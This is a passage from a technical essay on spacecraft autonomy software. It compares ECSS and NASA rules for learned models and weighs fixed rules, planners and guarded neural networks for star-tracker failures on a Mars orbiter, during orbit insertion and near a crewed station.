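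Removing the receiver might still be reasonable for a cheap probe far from anything it could hit, since its owner would bear most of the loss. It would be much harder to justify in a crowded orbit, where other operators would have no way to get a malfunctioning satellite to change course. NASA requires that crewed spacecraft be able to continue vital functions without help from Earth, but this requirement does not justify preventing such help.

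## What current standards require, and one function designed three ways

European space standards name only one of the three properties as a quality goal, and only for learned models. The general ECSS software assurance standard requires suppliers to define quality through ten characteristics: functionality, reliability, maintainability, reusability, suitability for safety, security, usability, efficiency, portability and software development effectiveness. The list does not include simplicity, verifiability or predictability.

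ECSS has a second list in its 2024 machine learning handbook. The list comes from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project in which researchers and certification experts from the aviation, rail and car industries studied learned models in critical systems. The eight properties are auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Only maintainability is on both lists. Verifiability is only on the second, and neither includes simplicity or predictability.

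Explainability and robustness are close to simplicity and predictability, but they are not good substitutes. A tool might explain a decision after it is made by showing which pixels led a network to label a patch of ground as sand, whereas a reviewer who understands a simple program can work out the decision beforehand. Robustness includes giving similar outputs for similar inputs, but an operator who knows that 20 °C and 21 °C will lead to nearly the same command still doesn't know what the command will be.

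The detailed requirements matter more than the names, and they cover more ground. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist of the evidence needed to approve software for crewed flights, covers the three properties more evenly than the European documents do:

| Property | ECSS software assurance standard | ECSS machine learning handbook | NASA checklist for crewed missions |
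|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reports on design complexity; removal of unreachable code from critical software | The complexity of the function is one of six factors for classifying uses of AI | Cyclomatic complexity results |
| Verifiability | Suggested measures include full branch coverage, source code inspection and formal proof | On the list of eight | Test coverage, and links from each hazard to the tests of its controls |
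| Predictability | A note about the predictability of the supplier's process, not of the software | Robustness to unusual inputs | Worst-case running times; tests with injected faults and false signals |

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) comes closer to what operators would mean by predictability. It covers the onboard functions that people need to operate an uncrewed spacecraft "in any nominal or predefined contingency situation". The word "predefined" excludes the unforeseen situations in which autonomy is most valuable.

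### European and NASA rules on learned models

ECSS wrote the handbook because its ordinary requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, and meeting them cannot show that a learned model is fit for critical use. A network with fixed weights can also be deterministic, so the harder problem is probably that reviewers cannot inspect its logic or trace it to written requirements.

The handbook does not cover category A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. It allows learned models in category B, which can include functions whose failure would lose the mission, but recommends a safety cage around them. ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually let some learned models do critical work without a cage. It considers training models on board a spacecraft generally unsuitable, except for fairly simple ones. One reason is that the software may start to favour actions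 that produce useful training data over actions that help the mission.

All of this is guidance, and each project still sets its own rules. A binding standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, is supposed to cover the engineering, verification and validation of machine learning software. A chart from ECSS (2025) showed it as in production or planned in October 2025, and it was still not listed in ECSS's *Active Standards* in June 2026.

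NASA's 2026 guidance recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, which is a documented argument covering the hazards, the protections against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. The guidance states, "No provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles." But it still allows such roles if the project has a vetted plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why it needs AI and whether anything else checks the AI's actions.

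These positions are compatible if approval is based on the whole system. A project cannot prove that its network will always choose correctly, but it may be able to show that a wrong choice cannot cause harm. This gives projects a strong reason to use guards. The guidance applies to NASA's own projects, so it would not stop a company such as AstroForge from putting a learned model in charge of a private probe.

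Learned models must also meet NASA's ordinary software requirements. Since code coverage means little for a neural network, NASA asks developers to show that each component of the network affects its outputs. For the small thruster-control network described earlier, testers could switch off each of the 128 hidden units in turn and look for an input where this changes the command. This would find units that have no effect, but a harmful unit would pass the test because it does affect the output.

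NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* calls for continuous testing on the grounds that AI systems keep learning after deployment. Most learned models in space today are frozen, so that reason does not apply to them, but continuous testing is still sensible because the spacecraft changes. ECSS gives the example of an ageing camera whose pictures become darker than any in the training data.

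### How aviation compares

Aviation is further along in its planning but has not solved the problem either. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on AI since 2019 and has more than 500 members. ECSS expected the group's process standard for certifying learned models to be published in 2023 and hoped to adapt much of it for space, but the group missed that date.

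The space handbook excludes learned models from only the most serious failure category, while Europe's aviation safety agency initially excludes them from two. The scales do not match exactly, but the space guidance seems somewhat more permissive. ECSS has adopted the agency's three levels of AI. A probe that has to repair itself on the far side of Mars is at the third, independent level, which the agency's guidance does not yet cover.

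Aviation can also gather far more evidence than spaceflight. It aims for less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. By the rule for clean test runs, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without such an event. A single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years, but 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82. Even 82 years is much too long to wait before approving a new system, so aviation also depends on arguments about the design. A planetary probe may perform its most dangerous manoeuvre only once, so its engineers have little evidence beyond the design and the simulations.

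### Recovering from a failed star tracker

A star tracker photographs the stars and compares them with a catalogue to work out which way the spacecraft is pointing. Suppose the tracker on a Mars orbiter stops working during an observation. The orbiter also has a spare tracker, coarse Sun sensors and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The software can estimate the orientation from the gyroscopes alone, but the error grows by 0.1 degrees an hour. If the main antenna has to point within half a degree of Earth, the software has five hours to fix the problem.

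ECSS requires the supplier to identify the requirements for how the software should respond to each hardware failure in the project's analysis, and to verify that it responds correctly. This applies to all four criticality categories. The three designs below each meet it differently.

**A fixed rule.** The software follows four steps:

1. If the tracker gives no valid reading for 60 seconds, stop the observation.
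2. Use the Sun sensors to turn the solar panels towards the Sun.
3. Switch to a simple antenna that does not need accurate pointing.
4. Wait for instructions.

This is easy to specify and test, but sunlight can blind a healthy tracker for a few minutes. If that happens six times a year and each safe mode interrupts observations for three days, the mission loses 18 days, or about 5% of the year. Raising the limit from 60 seconds to 30 minutes would avoid most of these losses without making the program more complex, and the gyroscope error would grow by only 0.05 degrees in that time.

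**A planner** uses a model of how the spacecraft's parts work and depend on one another. For example, the tracker and a camera might share a power switch. If the camera still works, the switch is probably fine and the tracker has failed. If both have stopped working, a broken switch is more likely, because that single fault explains both failures. The planner then searches for a series of actions that restores accurate pointing, such as turning on the spare tracker, letting it warm up, comparing its readings with those of the gyroscopes and resuming the observation.

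A model with ten parts, each with three possible states, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a model checker can easily examine. However, this check cannot reveal that the model itself is wrong. If somebody entered the spare tracker's mounting angle with the wrong sign, the planner could carry out a logical recovery and still point the antenna away from Earth.

ECSS would probably treat the planner as a special case, although it is not a learned model. The handbook calls for AI-specific verification whenever a decision tree cannot easily describe the software's logic, even if people wrote all the code.

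**A learned model inside a guard.** Engineers train a network on thousands of simulated faults. The network reads the sensors every second and picks a recovery action. It might detect that the tracker's readings are getting noisier and switch to the spare before the tracker fails. The guard starts the fixed rule's safe mode if the telescope is about to turn within 45 degrees of the Sun, if the battery falls below 40%, or if the recovery takes more than two hours.

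As long as the guard works, these three kinds of mistake usually lose at most two hours more than the fixed rule would have. But the network might also accept readings from a tracker that is wrong by one degree. The spacecraft would stay within the guard's limits, and the coarse Sun sensors could not detect the error. The spacecraft's observations would be useless until somebody noticed the error.

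| | Fixed rule | Planner | Learned model inside a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | High | Medium, because reviewers must understand the model of the spacecraft | Low for the network, high for the guard |
| Verifiability | High, with only a few paths to test | High for the logic, lower for the match between model and hardware | High for the guard's limits, low for the network's choices |
| Predictability | Operators know it will end in safe mode | Operators can run a copy on the ground to see what it would do | Operators can foresee the limits but not always the action |
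| Evidence needed | Tests of every path with the final software | The same, plus model checking and comparison with real hardware | Tests of the guard, thousands of simulated faults, and tests with corrupted memory |
| Human role | Diagnose the fault and restart observations | Maintain the model and review the recovery afterwards | Set the limits and approve each version of the network |
| Cost of a wrong answer | A few days of observations | Some lost observations, or the mission if the model allows something dangerous | Usually some lost observations |

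The handbook recommends the tests with corrupted memory. Radiation can flip a single bit in one of the network's stored numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit changes 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

For this orbiter, the fixed rule with a 30-minute limit looks like the best choice. A permanent tracker failure is rare, and three lost days matter little in a mission that lasts years. A planner would be easier to justify on a spacecraft that cannot contact Earth for weeks or has only one chance to make an observation. The learned model could send its useful early warning to operators without having any authority to act on it.

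### The same failure during orbit insertion

Now suppose the tracker fails while the probe is arriving at Mars. To enter orbit, the probe has to slow down by 1,000 metres per second in a 30-minute engine burn. If it slows by less than 700 metres per second, it will fly past the planet. If the tracker fails after ten minutes, the probe will have slowed by only about 333 metres per second. Safe mode would shut down the engine and probably lose the mission. At Mars's greatest distance from Earth, operators could not help, since a message and its reply would take 44 minutes.

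The fixed rule therefore has to be to ignore the tracker instead, hold the direction with the gyroscopes, and burn until the accelerometers show a total velocity change of 1,000 metres per second. The gyroscope error grows by only about 0.03 degrees over the remaining 20 minutes, so a very simple program handles this failure almost perfectly. It also handles a weak engine without advance planning, since at 80% thrust the burn lasts 37.5 minutes instead of 30.

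The software is slightly less simple because it now needs two opposite responses to the same failure and a way to choose between them. If it returns to the normal rule too early, a tracker failure could shut down the engine. If it never returns, the probe will ignore a failed tracker for the rest of the mission. Reviewers need to check these transitions as carefully as the rules themselves.

Combinations of faults are much harder. Suppose the tracker fails, and then one of the two gyroscopes indicates that the probe is steady while the other indicates that it is turning at half a degree per second. If the software uses the wrong one, the engine will point 5 degrees off after ten seconds and 30 degrees off after a minute. At 30 degrees, only 87% of the thrust slows the probe, and a force equal to half the thrust pushes it sideways.

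The Sun sensors can usually show whether the probe is really turning, because a real turn should make the Sun appear to move by about 5 degrees in ten seconds. This does not work if the probe is rotating about the line to the Sun, because the Sun then appears to stay still. Engineers could write a rule for this case if they thought of it, but 20 possible faults make 190 pairs. A planner with a good model could work out the answer without a rule for each pair, provided it finished in about ten seconds. A learned model would produce an answer in time, but the answer might be wrong.

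| | Fixed rule that keeps burning | Planner | Learned model inside a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | High for single faults, lower with each combination added | Medium | Low, and the guard needs its own program to complete the burn |
| Verifiability | High for the listed faults | High if engineers limit the number of plans | Good for the backup burn, low for the network's choices |
| Predictability | High for the listed faults | The deadline is certain only if the search is short | The answer comes on time but is harder to foresee |
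| Evidence needed | Simulations of the full burn with every listed fault | The same, plus combinations of faults and worst-case running times | The same, plus proof that the backup can take over at any moment |
| Human role | Approve the rule and the list of faults before arrival | Also approve the model and its priorities | Also approve the network and freeze it well before arrival |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Possibly the mission | Possibly the mission | Possibly the mission |

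The guard's backup can be the fixed rule, which is much simpler than a program that has to land among boulders. But the guard offers the least protection in the situation where the network could help most, because it cannot identify the correct gyroscope any better than the fixed rule can. It might overrule the network when the network is right, or let a mistake through.

A third gyroscope would be a better solution, because the software could then ignore whichever one disagreed with the other two, and engineers could test that rule thoroughly. The extra unit adds mass and cost, but the project team should compare this with the cost of developing a planner or a learned model and gathering the evidence to approve it.

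### How a guard changes the category

On an uncrewed Mars probe, the worst result of a bad recovery is usually the loss of the mission, so an accepted guard could lower the orbiter's learned model from category B to C, as with the planner and battery monitor described earlier. The model would then not need independent third-party verification, which ECSS requires for categories A and B but not for C.

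The reduction is harder to get for orbit insertion, because a backup has to work in all conditions except its own failure, and the fixed rule cannot always handle a disagreement between two gyroscopes. Unless the supplier solves this problem, for example by adding a third gyroscope, the learned model should stay in category B.

Now put the tracker-recovery software on a cargo ship that is approaching a crewed station. If the software gets the orientation wrong, the ship may fire its thrusters in the wrong direction and hit the station. The category rule then works as follows:

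1. A collision could kill the crew, so a learned model that performs this function without a backup is in category A, which the machine learning handbook does not cover.
2. Engineers add a software guard that measures the distance and speed independently and makes the ship retreat if it gets too close or too fast.
3. If the guard meets the conditions for a backup, the learned model moves to category B and the handbook applies.
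4. The guard itself is in category A, because lives now depend on it when the learned model fails.

The guard has to be small because of the fourth step. If it needs a neural network to recognise the station, the project again has a learned model in category A. A hardware guard, or a procedure in which the crew orders a retreat when they have enough time, would avoid the need for category A software.

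The supplier also has to keep the two programs apart. If they share memory and the supplier cannot prevent the learned model from overwriting the guard's data, ECSS requires both programs to take the higher category. The learned model then returns to category A, so adding the guard has not lowered the model's category. Separate computers are the clearest solution, and Europe's ATV cargo ship ran its guard on a separate computer. ECSS also accepts isolated processes or a ban on shared memory.

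Moving from category A to B doesn't change which clauses of the ECSS software assurance standard apply. Other standards may treat the two categories differently, but for a learned model the main benefit of the move is that the handbook applies at all.

Classifying software as category B should not make it too easy to approve. ECSS lets the supplier choose and justify the measures for critical software, and some of the measures it suggests, such as source code inspection and full branch coverage, are almost meaningless for a neural network. Independent tests, failure statistics and design features that limit the effects of failures would be much more useful. A customer should reject a plan that relies on measures like code inspection and branch coverage.

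### Where the properties support each other and where they conflict

Limiting a planner can improve all three properties at once. Suppose it has six possible actions and may use at most four in a row. There are then 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 possible plans. Engineers can simulate every plan for each fault on their list, and operators can learn which ones to expect. If checking a plan takes five milliseconds, the whole search takes less than eight seconds, which is fast enough to deal with the disagreeing gyroscopes. Allowing up to eight actions in a row would raise the number of plans to about 2 million and the search time to nearly three hours. However, with the four-action limit, the planner can never find a recovery that needs more than four actions.

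Engineers could instead allow eight actions and make the planner stop after ten seconds and choose the best plan it has found. The answer would always arrive on time, but it would depend on how busy the processor was. A copy of the planner on the ground might choose a different plan, so the spacecraft's behaviour would be harder for operators to predict. Engineers can mostly avoid this by stopping the search after a fixed number of plans rather than a fixed time, but they still have to show that the processor can check that many plans before the deadline.

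Predictability sometimes requires extra code. A planner could send its plan to Earth and wait an hour for a veto before switching trackers. The switch would be less likely to surprise operators, but reviewers would have to check the code that sends the plan, waits and handles the reply. The extra code seems worthwhile for the orbiter, which has five hours to recover, but it would be useless during orbit insertion because no reply could arrive in time.

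Favoring simplicity, verifiability and predictability can reduce the spacecraft's chances of surviving a fault that nobody listed. The fixed rule is simple, thoroughly tested and easy to predict, but it may lose the probe. A planner might save it with a series of actions that no operator would have guessed. During orbit insertion, that chance justifies giving up some predictability, as long as the planner takes over only when the fixed rule doesn't cover the fault. The case for a planner is much weaker on the orbiter, where safe mode means losing three days.
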